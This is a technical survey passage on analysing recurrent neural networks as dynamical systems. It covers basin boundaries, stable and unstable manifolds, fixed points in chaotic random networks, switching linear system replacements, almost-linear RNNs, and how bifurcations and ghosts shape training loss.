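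A basin boundary need not contain a fixed point, as the repelling cycle at r = 1/2 shows. Dabholkar and Barak developed a method for learning a function that is zero on basin boundaries, and they built a system with no fixed points to test it. The system has attracting cycles at r = 1 and r = 3, and the repelling cycle at r = 2 is the boundary between their basins. The learned function was correctly zero at r = 2.

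### Tracing boundaries in piecewise-linear networks

*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) builds these manifolds piece by piece in networks of rectified linear units, starting from a saddle found by SCYFI, the search algorithm described earlier. The update is linear within the saddle's region, so the attracting eigenvectors there give the first piece of the stable manifold exactly.

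The algorithm then samples points on this piece and runs them backwards until they enter neighbouring regions. In each new region, it fits a flat piece to these points using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Where the dynamics spiral, the manifold can bend, so the algorithm uses a version of this technique for curved surfaces. It then repeats the process from the new pieces, continuing across the state space. For the unstable manifold, it runs the points forwards.

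Running a network backwards is difficult because undoing a step requires knowing which units were above zero before it, and that depends on the earlier state, which is unknown. The algorithm guesses which region the earlier state was in, solves for that state, and runs it forwards one step to check that it reaches the known state. If it doesn't, the algorithm tries the region containing the solution it just found, then the neighbouring regions.

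This works only if every state has a single predecessor, which is not true of every network. In the two-unit network with mutual inhibition from an earlier section, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both go to (0.5, 0.5) in one step. A network is reversible if the determinants of its Jacobians have the same sign in all regions, but in that example the determinant is −0.75 where both units are active and 0.25 elsewhere. Eisenmann and colleagues therefore penalize negative determinants during training. Applying the penalty to only 1 percent of the regions, chosen from those that trajectories visit, made the networks almost completely reversible. The penalty suits models fitted to data from physical systems, which are usually reversible themselves, but an analyst who receives an already trained network cannot assume it is reversible.

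Eisenmann and colleagues first tested their method on two-variable maps with known manifolds, and the computed manifolds matched. In two cases, the boundary belonged to a saddle cycle of three or four steps, which a search only for fixed points would have missed. For larger networks, they compared states on the computed manifold with randomly chosen states. They divided each state's squared distance from the saddle at its closest approach by its squared starting distance, then combined the results into a score whose best value is 1.

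| Network | Units | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the Duffing oscillator, which has two resting states | 2 | 0.97 |
| Fitted to a simulated choice between two options | 15 | 0.95 |
| Fitted to the Lorenz model of convection | 3 | 0.78 |
| Fitted to the voltage of a cortical neuron | 25 | 0.76 |

The neuron's low score makes the result look worse than it is, because typical states on the manifold came extremely close to the saddle. However, a quarter of the random states came at least as close as the manifold state that stayed farthest away. Eisenmann and colleagues attribute this partly to rounding errors, which build up when an eigenvalue near 1 makes the approach slow.

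The network has a stable resting state and an attracting cycle of 38 steps, which corresponds to the neuron's spiking. The resting state is about 1.2 from the boundary and the lowest point of the cycle is about 2.3 from it, so it takes a smaller push to start the spiking than to stop it at that point in the cycle. This difference could not have been worked out from the eigenvalues at the resting state.

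The method is practical only when the manifold occupies few regions or the analyst restricts the method to regions that contain data. It also requires finding the right saddles first.

### Crossing manifolds and chaos

If the stable and unstable manifolds of a saddle cross away from the saddle, a state at the crossing came from the saddle and will return to it. Every earlier and later state on its trajectory also lies on both manifolds, so one crossing implies infinitely many, packed more and more tightly near the saddle. The unstable manifold must fold back and forth to pass through them all. By the Smale–Birkhoff theorem, if the manifolds cut through each other rather than merely touch, the system contains a chaotic set, where nearby trajectories separate exponentially.

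Eisenmann and colleagues found such crossings in a two-variable map, and they matched an exact calculation. The chaotic set in that map is an attractor, but the theorem does not guarantee this. A chaotic set can also repel nearby states, in which case most trajectories move irregularly for a while and then settle at an ordinary fixed point or cycle.

In an 80-unit network fitted to a human electrocardiogram, they found a crossing between the manifolds of two different saddles and took it as confirmation of chaos. The crossing alone is not enough, because it implies chaos only if other trajectories lead back from the second saddle to the first. In the idealized three-bit memory described earlier, trajectories run from the points on the faces of the cube to the saddles on its edges, yet the system is not chaotic.

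The better evidence is the network's largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. A positive value on a bounded attractor indicates chaos. They estimated 0.0074 per step, at which a small separation doubles about every 94 steps. They considered this too small to establish chaos on its own, but it is about nine times the standard deviation across five starting states.

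Chaos also limits the manifold algorithm, because the manifolds can fold into fractals that no finite set of flat or curved pieces can describe.

### Fixed points in large random networks

Training often begins with a large network of random weights, which can already be chaotic. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2022), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated where the fixed points of such networks lie. Their model is the continuous network from the first section with h = tanh and a constant random input to each unit. The recurrent weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance g²/N. Without input, a large network like this becomes chaotic when g exceeds 1.

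The Kac–Rice formula gives the average density of fixed points at any state. It multiplies the probability density of zero velocity at that state by the average absolute value of the Jacobian's determinant, given that the velocity is zero. The resulting average number of fixed points grows exponentially with the number of units. In one network of 100 units, a numerical search found about 40,000 fixed points.

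These fixed points lie in a thin spherical shell around the origin, and the trajectories lie in another thin shell with a larger radius. The shells are thin because the squared distance from the origin is a sum over many nearly independent units, so its variation is small relative to its size. As N grows, the overlap between the two shells vanishes. All the fixed points are unstable in the chaotic regime because the eigenvalues at each one fill a disc centred on −1 with a radius greater than 1.

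The fixed points still help predict the dynamics despite the gap between the shells. Stubenrauch and colleagues linearized the dynamics at the fixed point nearest to the current state and compared the predicted velocity with the real one. The correlation was about 0.5, so the prediction accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in velocity. Most of the error came from the difference in direction between the state and the fixed point, and little from the difference in radius. Stubenrauch and colleagues describe the fixed points as partially attracting landmarks. The published version, *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth, 2025), adds that each point repels along relatively few directions, and that fixed points and trajectories vary most along similar directions.

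A simpler model, in which the random forces are quadratic in the activities, gives a less favourable result. Fournier, Pacco and colleagues (2025), in *Non-reciprocal interactions and high-dimensional chaos*, calculated the properties of its fixed points and of its chaotic attractor separately. Exponentially many fixed points share the attractor's radius and mean activity, but they are not the most common kind, and the speed on the attractor never approaches zero. Fournier and colleagues conclude that chaos in this model cannot simply consist of trajectories lingering near unstable fixed points. The two results are compatible, because a fixed point can influence the direction of motion even if the state never slows down near it.

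In such models, the average number of fixed points can differ from the typical number, because a few rare networks with enormous numbers of them can dominate the average (*Typical number and stability of equilibria in large non-reciprocal complex systems*, 2026). Stubenrauch and colleagues calculated the average, which is an upper limit on the typical number, though their simulations suggest that the two are close.

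The calculation assumes weights with no structure, and training adds structure, so trained networks may not have separate shells. In Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory network, feedback from the three outputs added a matrix of rank at most three to the random weights, which was enough to create eight attractors where trajectories come to rest. Still, the results show that finding unstable fixed points in a large network is not evidence that trajectories pass near them. An analyst who relies on these points should report how close the trajectories come and how well each linear system predicts the velocity there, particularly if the network was chaotic before training.

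### Checks and their limits

Comparing linear and quadratic terms along the trajectories reveals many failures of the linear approximation, but it misses the hidden oscillation because the system with that oscillation, like the cubic oscillator discussed with the sine-wave network, has no quadratic term.

Comparing the linear prediction with the full velocity is a stricter test, but systems with similar velocities can still behave differently over time. At r = 1, the predicted velocity is only 3 percent too large and points 14 degrees away from the true one, an error most analysts would accept. But the small inward error accumulates, so the linear system spirals into the origin while the real state keeps circling. Running the two systems side by side for the length of the task reveals the difference.

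The simplest way to find attractors that the fixed-point search missed is to simulate the network from many starting states. The choice of starting states matters more as the network gets larger. If a stable fixed point's basin is a ball with half the radius of the region being sampled, and all other starts lead to an oscillation, then a quarter of uniformly random starts reach the fixed point in two dimensions, but only about one in a million do in 20 dimensions. Random starts would then almost certainly find the oscillation and miss the fixed point, so it makes sense to also start from states that occur during the task and from slightly perturbed copies of the known fixed points.

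If two initial states lead to different attractors, the analyst can locate the boundary on the line between those states by repeatedly testing the midpoint. Twenty simulations narrow its position to about a millionth of the original distance, although each takes longer than the last because trajectories slow down near the boundary. This method covers only that line, whereas Dabholkar and Barak learn a function that covers a whole region. However, they have no guarantee that a small error in the function means a small error in the boundary. Training can also produce a function that is zero throughout one basin, or one that captures only some of the boundaries. For a three-unit network storing two bits, they needed two functions, one for each direction.

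Forward simulation finds only attracting cycles. In piecewise-linear networks, SCYFI can find unstable ones too. In other discrete networks, the analyst can search for states that return to themselves after k steps by minimizing the distance between the start and the end. This search works poorly for cycles that come from a differential equation. If we simulate the hidden oscillation in steps of 0.1, one turn takes about 62.7 steps, so no state on the loop returns exactly to itself after one turn. A search limited to exact returns could miss the loop, so it helps to look for near returns as well.

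The remaining option is to linearize along a whole trajectory, which doesn't require a fixed or slow point. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive steps shows how a small displacement from the trajectory changes over time, and its average exponential growth rates over a long run give the Lyapunov exponents. This also works when the input keeps changing.

The matrices have to be multiplied together, because their individual eigenvalues don't determine whether a disturbance grows over many steps. Suppose the Jacobian alternates between a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0) and another with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). Both have only zero eigenvalues, so each would seem to erase any disturbance. Applied in turn, however, they take (1, 0) to (0, 2) and then to (4, 0), doubling the disturbance at every step. The run also has to be long, because a non-normal network can temporarily amplify a disturbance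 that eventually decays.

Each set of exponents describes only the attractor that the trajectory reaches. In the system with the hidden oscillation, the exponents on the cycle are 0 and −1.5. The zero corresponds to a shift along the cycle, which neither grows nor shrinks. At the fixed point, both exponents are −1/4. A run that starts inside r = 1/2 converges to the fixed point, so it will give −1/4 for both exponents however long it lasts.

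## Replacing the network with switching linear systems

If a network computes through the linear dynamics around its fixed and slow points, a simulation that uses only those linear systems should behave like the network. The simulation needs a rule for choosing which linear system applies at each moment. Sussillo and Barak used the simplest rule, choosing the system around the slow point nearest to the current state.

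One test of the switching linear system used the network that stores its last two input pulses on a sheet of slow points and reports their average. The simulation uses 2,000 slow points from the sheet. At each step, it finds the slow point p closest to the state x, computes the velocity F(p) + A(x − p), where A is the Jacobian at p, and moves the state at that velocity for a short time.

They started each comparison by running the full network from a slow point through a random one-second pulse, then ran both the network and its replacement from the resulting state for 20 seconds. The test therefore covers how the state settles after a pulse, but not how the pulse moves it. The mean squared difference between the two was 0.0067 for the new value and 0.074 for the older value, which the network had to shift to make room for the new one.

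The pulses are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so always guessing zero would give a mean squared error of 1/3. The replacement's mean squared error is about 22 percent of that for the shifted value and 2 percent for the new one, which correspond to typical errors of 0.27 and 0.08. These percentages are approximate because the values stored at the starting points need not have the same spread as the pulses. If the two errors are independent, the average of the two values would be off by about 0.14, whereas the original network's output is typically within 0.0003 of its target.

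The linear systems therefore describe loading a value well but shifting one only roughly. The errors probably arise just after the pulse, while the state is still away from the sheet and the linear approximation is weakest. Once the state reaches the sheet, any error in its position persists along with the memory because two eigenvalues are near zero.

### Where two linear systems meet

In the one-unit network dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + u, used earlier to study held inputs, a nearest-point rule overestimates the velocity at the switch between linear systems. With u = 0, the network has attractors at ±1.92 and an unstable fixed point at 0, so for positive x the switch is at x = 0.96. There, the system around 0 gives a velocity of 0.96 and the system around the attractor gives 0.80, but the true velocity is 0.53. The switching system still settles at the right attractor, but it takes 4.8 time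 units to go from 0.1 to 1.8, while the original network takes 5.5.

Averaging the error over a whole trial can hide errors during switches if the state spends most of the trial at rest, where the linear systems are accurate. Reporting the error during switches separately is more informative.

The rule can also compensate for a missing fixed point. With u = 0, if the search had found only the two attractors, the rule would put the boundary halfway between them, which is again at 0. Every starting state would end at the correct memory. Only the timing would be wrong, because the state would leave the boundary at a speed of 1.6 instead of lingering there. With u = 0.3, the attractors are at −1.52 and 2.26, so the rule would put the boundary at 0.37, while the real one is at −0.32. States between these two values would go to the wrong attractor. Including the unstable point corrects this, but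 the u = 0 example shows that the list of fixed points can be incomplete even when every endpoint is correct.

### Switching linear systems and their recurrent form

The nearest-point replacement belongs to a family of models that statisticians and engineers had long fitted to data. A switching linear system has K linear systems, called modes, and a discrete variable z that records which one is active. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, write the update as

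xₜ₊₁ = A_k xₜ + b_k + noise, with k = zₜ₊₁.

In the ordinary version, the probability of each mode at the next step depends only on the current mode and not on the state x, so the model cannot learn that a switch happens whenever the state enters a particular region. This rule also makes the time spent in a mode very irregular. If a mode lasts 20 steps on average, the chance of leaving it within five steps is 23 percent, and the chance of still being in it after 40 steps is 13 percent.

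In the recurrent version, the state affects the switch. With two modes, the probability that mode 1 comes next is

1/(1 + e^(−(R·xₜ + r))),

where R is a vector of weights and r is a number that may depend on the current mode. The probability is one half on the flat surface R·x + r = 0 and approaches 0 or 1 on either side. With more modes, the model decides whether to use mode 1, then, if not, whether to use mode 2, and so on. The order of the modes therefore matters, and Linderman and colleagues chose it with a separate fit before the main one.

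One comparison of the recurrent and ordinary models used simulated data in which a two-dimensional state moves around an oval track, governed by four modes. The models received only ten noisy measurements at each of 10,000 steps. The recurrent model recovered the four modes and the track, apart from a change of coordinates that the data could not determine, and the new trajectories it generated went around the oval. Trajectories from the ordinary model looked nothing like the original because its switches did not depend on where the state was.

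The nearest-point rule is a recurrent switch without randomness. The squared distance from x to p is |x|² − 2p·x + |p|², so the nearest point is the one with the largest value of p·x − |p|²/2. Because this value is linear in x, the boundaries between regions are flat, as in the recurrent model. The main difference is that a switching model has to learn its matrices, which would have 20 million entries for 2,000 modes and 100 variables, while Sussillo and Barak computed all of theirs from the network's 10,000 recurrent weights.

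The analyst also has to choose the number of modes or infer it from the data. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Fox, Sudderth and colleagues, 2010) infers it, using a prior distribution that doesn't fix the number in advance.

### Training a network together with its replacement

In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) train the network and a switching linear system at the same time. They wanted to remove three difficulties of the standard method: it needs a separate search for fixed points after training, it does not specify which fixed point to use at a given state, and its errors build up when the linear systems run for many steps.

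The switching system has its own state y. At each step, a second network E, called the expansion network, reads this state and proposes a point e around which to linearize:

eₜ = E(yₜ₋₁)
yₜ = eₜ + A(eₜ)(yₜ₋₁ − eₜ) + J_inp(eₜ)(uₜ − u*).

Here A and J_inp are the main network's Jacobians with respect to its state and its input, computed at the point eₜ and the held input u*, so the switching system has no matrices of its own. Because E can return any point, the switching system can use a few isolated linear systems or a continuous range of them without adding parameters.

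Training minimizes a weighted sum of four terms. G is the main network's update and x its state.

| Term | What it penalizes | Weight in the three experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Network's task loss | wrong outputs from the main network | 3, 1, 1 |
| Switching system's task loss | wrong outputs from the switching system | 1, 1, 1 |
| Σ\|eₜ − G(eₜ, u*)\|² | expansion points that are not fixed | 100, 100, 100 |
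| Σ\|yₜ − xₜ\|² | differences between the two states | 10, 10, 20 |

The third term replaces the fixed-point search. Each part of the sum is twice the speed function q at an expansion point. The standard method lowers q by moving a candidate point while the trained network's weights stay fixed, whereas here training lowers q by adjusting the weights of both networks. After training, E gives an approximate fixed or slow point for any state without further optimization.

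This term needs its large weight because E could otherwise imitate the network well with expansion points that are not nearly fixed. The expansion point has as many components as the next state, so E could often output a point whose linearization gives the desired next state. An accurate switching system is therefore evidence for the fixed-point explanation only if q is small at the points it uses. The update equation also reduces the risk somewhat by omitting the constant displacement G(e, u*) − e, which Sussillo and Barak kept in their version. With that constant included, E could return the current state at every step and, at the held input, reproduce the network exactly without using any fixed points.

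Smith and colleagues applied the method to three tasks:

| Task | Main network | Linear systems used | Same task without joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit memory | GRU, 100 units | eight, one per memory, with no saddles | attractors with saddles between them |
| Adding up one of two inputs, depending on context | ungated, 128 units | a continuous line for each context | essentially the same |
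| Reproducing neural activity during reaching | GRU, 100 units | one | also one |

For the first two tasks, the switching system was compared with the standard method across ten training runs, each from a different random starting point. The standard method linearized a separately trained network around the nearest fixed or slow point. Its linear systems diverged when run for many steps, so they were restarted from the network's true state at every step. The switching system ran without restarts for the whole 25-step trial and still had a much lower error. This is a strong result for the combined method, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the expansion network, because the two methods linearized different networks. Applying the standard method to the jointly trained networks would show how much of the improvement came from networks that are easier to linearize.

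In the context task, the target is the running sum of the relevant input. Computing this sum is exactly linear once the context is known. In each context, the switching system had one eigenvalue of 1, and its other modes decayed rapidly. The selection vector changed with context, as Mante and colleagues had found in their network.

For the reaching task, they used recordings of 202 neurons over 2,296 trials and put the jointly trained pair inside LFADS, a model that infers a network's dynamics from neural activity. The same linear system governed every step of every trial. Its top four rotation frequencies closely matched those from jPCA, a separate method for finding rotations in population activity. (A later section covers what such fitted models can reveal about the brain.)

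### When joint training changes the explanation

In the three-bit task, joint training changed the GRU's mechanism. The network had eight marginally stable points instead of the usual attractors and saddles, and each point typically had two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. A separate numerical search confirmed these points and, with a looser cutoff, found more marginally stable points between them, where the saddles would have been.

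To work out how this network flips a bit, Smith and colleagues took the dot products of the leading left eigenvectors at each of the eight points with the effects of the six possible pulses. Only the three pulses that would change a stored bit had a noticeable effect. Each of these moves the state towards the new memory, without a saddle determining the outcome.

The task rarely required holding a bit for long. At every step, each input was equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1, so a bit went without a pulse for five steps in a row only 0.4 percent of the time. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.975 decays by 12 percent over five steps, which is easy to tolerate. Still, the ordinary GRU learned attractors and saddles on the same inputs, so the task alone does not explain the change.

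Joint training that started from the weights of the ordinary GRU also replaced its attractors and saddles with the marginally stable points. The method therefore cannot explain an existing network if the network's weights are free to change. An analyst could instead freeze the weights and train only E. The error would probably be larger, but it would measure how well switching between fixed points describes that network.

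Another limitation is that choosing the expansion point is itself a computation. In the three-bit network, the linear systems describe what happens near each memory, but E determines which system applies. E has at least 20,000 weights in this experiment, compared with about 30,000 recurrent weights in the GRU. The eigenvalues can therefore be clear while much of the nonlinear computation happens in E and remains unexplained.

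### Almost-linear networks

A network of rectified linear units is already a switching linear system, but it usually has far too many linear regions to examine. In *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024), Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues reduce the number by rectifying only P of a network's M units and leaving the others linear. With M = 20 and P = 2, the network has four regions instead of about a million. The linear units still provide enough variables to represent a complicated state.

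When one rectified unit switches on, only one column of the update matrix changes. The network multiplies that column by the unit's activity, which is zero at the boundary, so the updates on the two sides agree there. In most switching linear systems, including the nearest-point replacement, the update jumps at the boundaries.

The pattern of active units labels each region, so a trajectory becomes a sequence of labels. Brenner and colleagues recovered the simplest known piecewise-linear descriptions of the Lorenz and Rössler systems, two standard examples of chaos. They trained their networks on time series rather than on the states of another trained network. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) likewise treats almost-linear networks as switching surrogates for the system that produced the data. An analyst could fit such a surrogate to the recorded states of a trained network,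 but it would be a separate model whose fixed points might not match those of the original network.

Researchers can also train almost-linear networks directly on a task, which makes replacement unnecessary. *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* (Brenner and Koppe, 2026) reports that networks with few nonlinear units often match or outperform fully nonlinear ones when data are scarce or when the task requires switching between linear regimes.

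The number of fixed points sets a lower limit on the number of regions. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) point out that a region can hold at most one isolated fixed point, so a network with Q of them needs at least Q regions and at least log₂ Q rectified units. An idealized three-bit memory with 27 fixed points therefore needs at least five rectified units. A network may need more regions than this minimum, because some regions without fixed points may still be necessary to guide trajectories. In one chaotic system with five fixed points, the smallest description they show has six regions.

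Small networks are also hard to train. Tamura and Tanaka therefore started with ten rectified units and looked for units they could make linear without merging regions that contain different fixed points. They then retrained the reduced network, gradually making the chosen units linear over 200 training steps and using the larger network as a guide. The success rate in reaching a minimal network rose from about 48 percent with direct training to 92 percent for a two-bit memory with four rectified units, and from 29 to 78 percent for a three-bit memory with six.

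The successful reduced networks had stable points at all the expected memories, but only 55 percent of the saddles expected from an idealized grid in the two-bit task and 41 percent in the three-bit task. The larger networks they came from had 37 and 28 percent. The reduced networks are therefore closer to the idealized grid, which is useful for finding a simple model of the task. The difference also suggests that retraining moved or created saddles, so the saddles of a reduced network may not be those of the larger one.

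## How fixed points appear and disappear during training

The analyses so far have all assumed constant weights. As training changes the weights, fixed points can appear, disappear or change stability. Eisenmann and colleagues credit Doya with first pointing out, in 1992, that these changes, called bifurcations, can obstruct gradient descent even in a network of one unit. In 2013, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio similarly linked bifurcations to steep cliffs in the loss.

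The self-exciting unit from an earlier section, dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x) + u, shows the problem if we treat u as a trainable bias. Suppose each trial starts at −1.92 and lasts long enough for the state to settle, and the target for the final state is 0. At u = 0 the squared error is 3.7. Raising u moves the attractor towards zero, so gradient descent raises u. The error falls to 0.78 as u approaches 0.533, where the attractor vanishes. Just above that value, the state settles near 2.51, with an error of 6.3. No value of u makes the state settle between −0.88 and 0.88, so training u alone cannot reach the target.

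The attractor also becomes more sensitive to u near the bifurcation at u = 0.533. A small change in u moves the attractor by 1.2 times that change at u = 0 and by 6.2 times at u = 0.523, and the factor grows without bound as u approaches 0.533.

### What the eigenvalues do

In a smooth network, a fixed point can appear, vanish or change stability only when an eigenvalue reaches the stability boundary. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, study the five standard ways this happens in a discrete network as one parameter varies:

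| Bifurcation | Eigenvalue | What happens to an attractor |
|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node | one reaches 1 | it merges with a saddle and both vanish (in reverse, the pair appears) |
| Pitchfork | one passes 1 | it becomes a saddle, with a new attractor on each side |
| Transcritical | one passes 1 | it meets a saddle and the two exchange stability |
| Flip | one passes −1 | it loses stability, and the state alternates between two new points |
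| Neimark–Sacker | a complex pair passes magnitude 1 | it loses stability, and the state circles it on a closed loop |

The continuous-time version of the last of these is the Hopf bifurcation, in which the real part of a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses zero. The radius of the new cycle grows from zero as the square root of the distance past the bifurcation, and the imaginary part sets the cycle's initial frequency. The networks described earlier that learned a periodic task on strings went through a change of this kind. In another version, a repelling cycle shrinks onto the attractor, and the state then moves to a distant part of state space.

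Several types of bifurcation produce an eigenvalue of 1, so the analyst has to follow the fixed points on both sides of the bifurcation to identify its type. The map x → x + μ − x² has fixed points at ±0.1 when μ = 0.01, with eigenvalues 0.8 and 1.2. As μ falls to zero, both eigenvalues approach 1 and the points merge in a saddle-node bifurcation. In the pitchfork x → (1 + μ)x − x³, the origin has an eigenvalue of 1.01 at μ = 0.01, and the two new attractors, also at ±0.1, have eigenvalues of 0.98.

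A pitchfork normally requires symmetry, which a bias destroys. The one-unit network with self-excitation w and no bias goes through a pitchfork at w = 1. With a bias of 0.01, the original attractor moves smoothly upwards, and the second attractor appears together with a saddle at w ≈ 1.06. We should therefore expect mostly saddle-nodes in networks with trained biases, unless the task or architecture imposes a symmetry. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) describes a symmetric case, an 81-unit network that stores patterns as attractors. As it learned, the network went through a pitchfork and then saddle-nodes, which occurred in pairs because of the symmetry. It learned by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, so the result is not evidence about gradient descent.

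### Collisions with a border and escapes to infinity

Networks of rectified linear units have further bifurcations. With b = −0.1, the unit x → 0.5x + max(x, 0) + b has an attractor at −0.2 with eigenvalue 0.5 and a repeller at 0.2 with eigenvalue 1.5. As b rises to zero, both points reach the border at x = 0 and vanish in a border-collision bifurcation. Their eigenvalues stay at 0.5 and 1.5 as they approach the border, so monitoring the eigenvalues does not reveal that the points are about to vanish. A fixed point can also cross a border and survive with different stability, because a different linear system applies on the other side.

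In a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, a fixed point moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1. If the update for positive x is sx + 1, its fixed point is 1/(1 − s), which is 10 for s = 0.9 and 100 for s = 0.99. Once s exceeds 1, the solution is negative, where this update does not apply, so the fixed point is virtual.

### Two theorems about gradients

Eisenmann and colleagues proved two theorems about how these bifurcations affect the loss gradient in networks with the update xₜ₊₁ = L xₜ + W max(xₜ, 0) + b. Both assume a stable fixed point or cycle and apply to every initial state in its basin of attraction.

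At a degenerate transcritical bifurcation, the size of the gradient tends to infinity. Differentiating the fixed-point equation with respect to a parameter θ gives

∂x*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ g,

where J is the Jacobian and g is the parameter's direct effect on a single update. As an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, the inverse grows without limit. In the example above, the derivative of the fixed point with respect to s is 1/(1 − s)², which is 100 at s = 0.9 and 10,000 at s = 0.99. Other trajectories in the basin converge to the same point, so their derivatives eventually behave in the same way.

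The word "eventually" matters because the proof takes the limit of long trajectories. If s = 1 and the state starts at 0, the derivative after 100 steps is 4,950, which is large but finite. Hazelden and Shea-Brown find the same for smooth networks. At an eigenvalue of 1, sensitivity to the parameter grows in proportion to the number of steps, provided the parameter's direct effect on each step is bounded and nonzero. Longer trials therefore make the cliffs in the loss steeper. If the loss doesn't depend on the direction in which the state diverges, however, its gradient may stay finite.

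According to the other theorem, the gradient vanishes at a border collision. When unit m reaches the border, its activity is zero. The update multiplies each of the unit's outgoing weights by that activity, so the direct effect g of those weights is zero too. This argument covers only those weights and the unit's own entry in L, but Eisenmann and colleagues state the theorem for all the parameters, including the biases. The one-unit example is a counterexample because its attractor is at 2b, so the derivative of the attractor's position with respect to b is 2 right up to the collision. Training can therefore stall for some of the weights while the biases keep changing.

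### Do loss jumps coincide with bifurcations?

Eisenmann and colleagues first looked for the predicted cliffs in a network learning to repeat a cycle of 16 steps, with all but two of its parameters frozen. They used SCYFI, their search algorithm, to locate the bifurcations across the plane of these two parameters. The bifurcation curves ran along the cliffs in the loss, and in both training runs they show, the loss jumped as the parameters crossed a curve.

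They then followed the training of the cortical-neuron network in which SCYFI found the 39-step cycle. Its loss curve had several steep jumps. At one of them, a degenerate transcritical bifurcation made the state diverge towards minus infinity, although the network had already been producing realistic spikes. The bifurcation explains this failure well, but they examined only one jump in one training run.

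Other researchers disagree about how general the link is. Eisenmann and colleagues cite Ribeiro and colleagues, who found no connection between bifurcations and jumps in performance, and Rehmer and Kroll, who observed large gradients at bifurcation boundaries. These results can be compatible, because a bifurcation affects the loss only if the training trajectories pass near the states involved and the trials are long enough for the difference to develop. For example, in the two-unit memory of Ságodi and colleagues, three fixed points replaced one with almost no effect over 10 time units.

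If bifurcations cause the jumps, preventing bifurcations should make training smoother. Generalized teacher forcing replaces the network's state x at each training step with a mixture, (1 − α)x + αx̂, where x̂ is a state inferred from the data. This multiplies the Jacobian by 1 − α. The original Jacobian's norm is at most r, the sum of the norms of L and W, so if (1 − α)r is below 1, no eigenvalue can reach 1 and a degenerate transcritical bifurcation is impossible. For r = 2, this requires α above 0.5.

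Eisenmann and colleagues trained a ten-unit network on a two-dimensional cycle. Without forcing, the loss jumped sharply several times, even though they limited the size of the gradients. With forcing at α = 0.1, the loss curve was smooth and the loss was much lower. However, α = 0.1 meets the theorem's condition only if r is below about 1.11, so the theorem may not explain this improvement. Forcing also keeps the state close to the data, which helps training in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of bifurcations. The theorem's guarantee also does not apply when the network runs freely after training, because its Jacobian no longer has the factor 1 − α.

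### Why some subtasks get worse

Hazelden and Shea-Brown explain why a single bifurcation can help one part of a task and harm another. They study the matrix D of derivatives of all the states visited in training with respect to all the parameters, because gradient descent turns errors in the states into parameter changes through this matrix. Let μ be the parameter combination that controls the bifurcation, and v the direction in state space along which it happens. If sensitivity to μ outweighs everything else, then

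D ≈ (dα/dμ ⊗ v) ∂μ/∂θ,

where α is now the displacement along v at each time step. The parameters then affect the states almost entirely by changing μ. (For a complex pair, two directions take the place of v.)

Suppose raising μ slightly lowers the loss on one subtask by 3 units and raises it on another by 1. Gradient descent on the combined loss will raise μ, even though this makes performance on the second subtask worse. Hazelden and Shea-Brown call this "tunnel vision".

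They confirmed the approximation in 32-unit networks built to contain each of the five bifurcations. They also followed networks through training. In one that learned to copy another network's trajectories, the loss dropped sharply near a pitchfork bifurcation. In a task that combined a fixed point with an orbit, the approximation predicted whether the main subtask losses would rise or fall near isolated bifurcations. Predicting the direction of a change is better evidence than a coincidence in timing. In a network learning 15 tasks, they found only that peaks in the size of D coincided with changes in the dynamics for MemoryPro, the delayed-response task described earlier. They caution that such a peak need not mark an exact bifurcation.

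### Abrupt learning without a bifurcation

A loss can also drop suddenly when no fixed point appears or vanishes. Dinc and colleagues demonstrated this with the canonical ghost equation, dk/dt = r + k², training only r. In their delayed-activation task, the output must stay at 0 for a time T and then be 1 for another T. The state starts at k = 0, and the output switches on when k escapes to infinity, at π/(2√r). The loss is the total time for which the output is wrong:

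ℓ(r) = |T − π/(2√r)| if r ≥ r*/4, and ℓ(r) = T otherwise,

where r* = π²/(4T²) is the best value. At r*/4 the output would switch on just as the trial ends. Below that it stays off throughout, so a small change in r makes no difference and the gradient is zero. Dinc and colleagues call this the no-learning zone. It includes negative r, where a fixed point stops the state, but also small positive r, where the ghost is merely too slow.

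When r is above r*/4, the gradient has magnitude π/(4r^(3/2)), so the loss is nearly flat at large r and steep near r*. When training started from r = 10r*, with T = 100 and a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the loss stayed on a plateau and then fell abruptly around epoch 1,500. This drop occurred without a bifurcation, since r remained positive.

The gradient does not shrink to zero at the minimum. It switches between −2T³/π² and 2T³/π², so r bounces from side to side. A downward step of 3r*/4 from the minimum lands in the no-learning zone, which gives a critical learning rate of

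(3π⁴/32) T⁻⁵,

or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for T = 100. Dividing the loss by T, as in a mean squared error, changes the exponent to −4. Doubling the delay therefore requires a learning rate 16 or 32 times smaller. This is an exact result for plain gradient descent on a one-parameter model with an infinitely sharp output, and simulations of that model agreed with it.

Trained networks behaved similarly. In the rank-one network described earlier, the loss dropped when the ghost formed, and Dinc and colleagues found exactly one fixed point after every epoch. At a higher learning rate, a saddle-node bifurcation trapped the state and left the gradient near zero.

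More complicated tasks involved both bifurcations and ghosts. A rank-two network had to report, after a delay, which of two cues it had received. Its first drop in loss came with a bifurcation that created an attractor for each cue. The network could then tell the cues apart, but it responded too early. A later drop came with two ghosts, which delayed the responses. In a full-rank network trained on the same task, two new fixed points also appeared before the ghost did.

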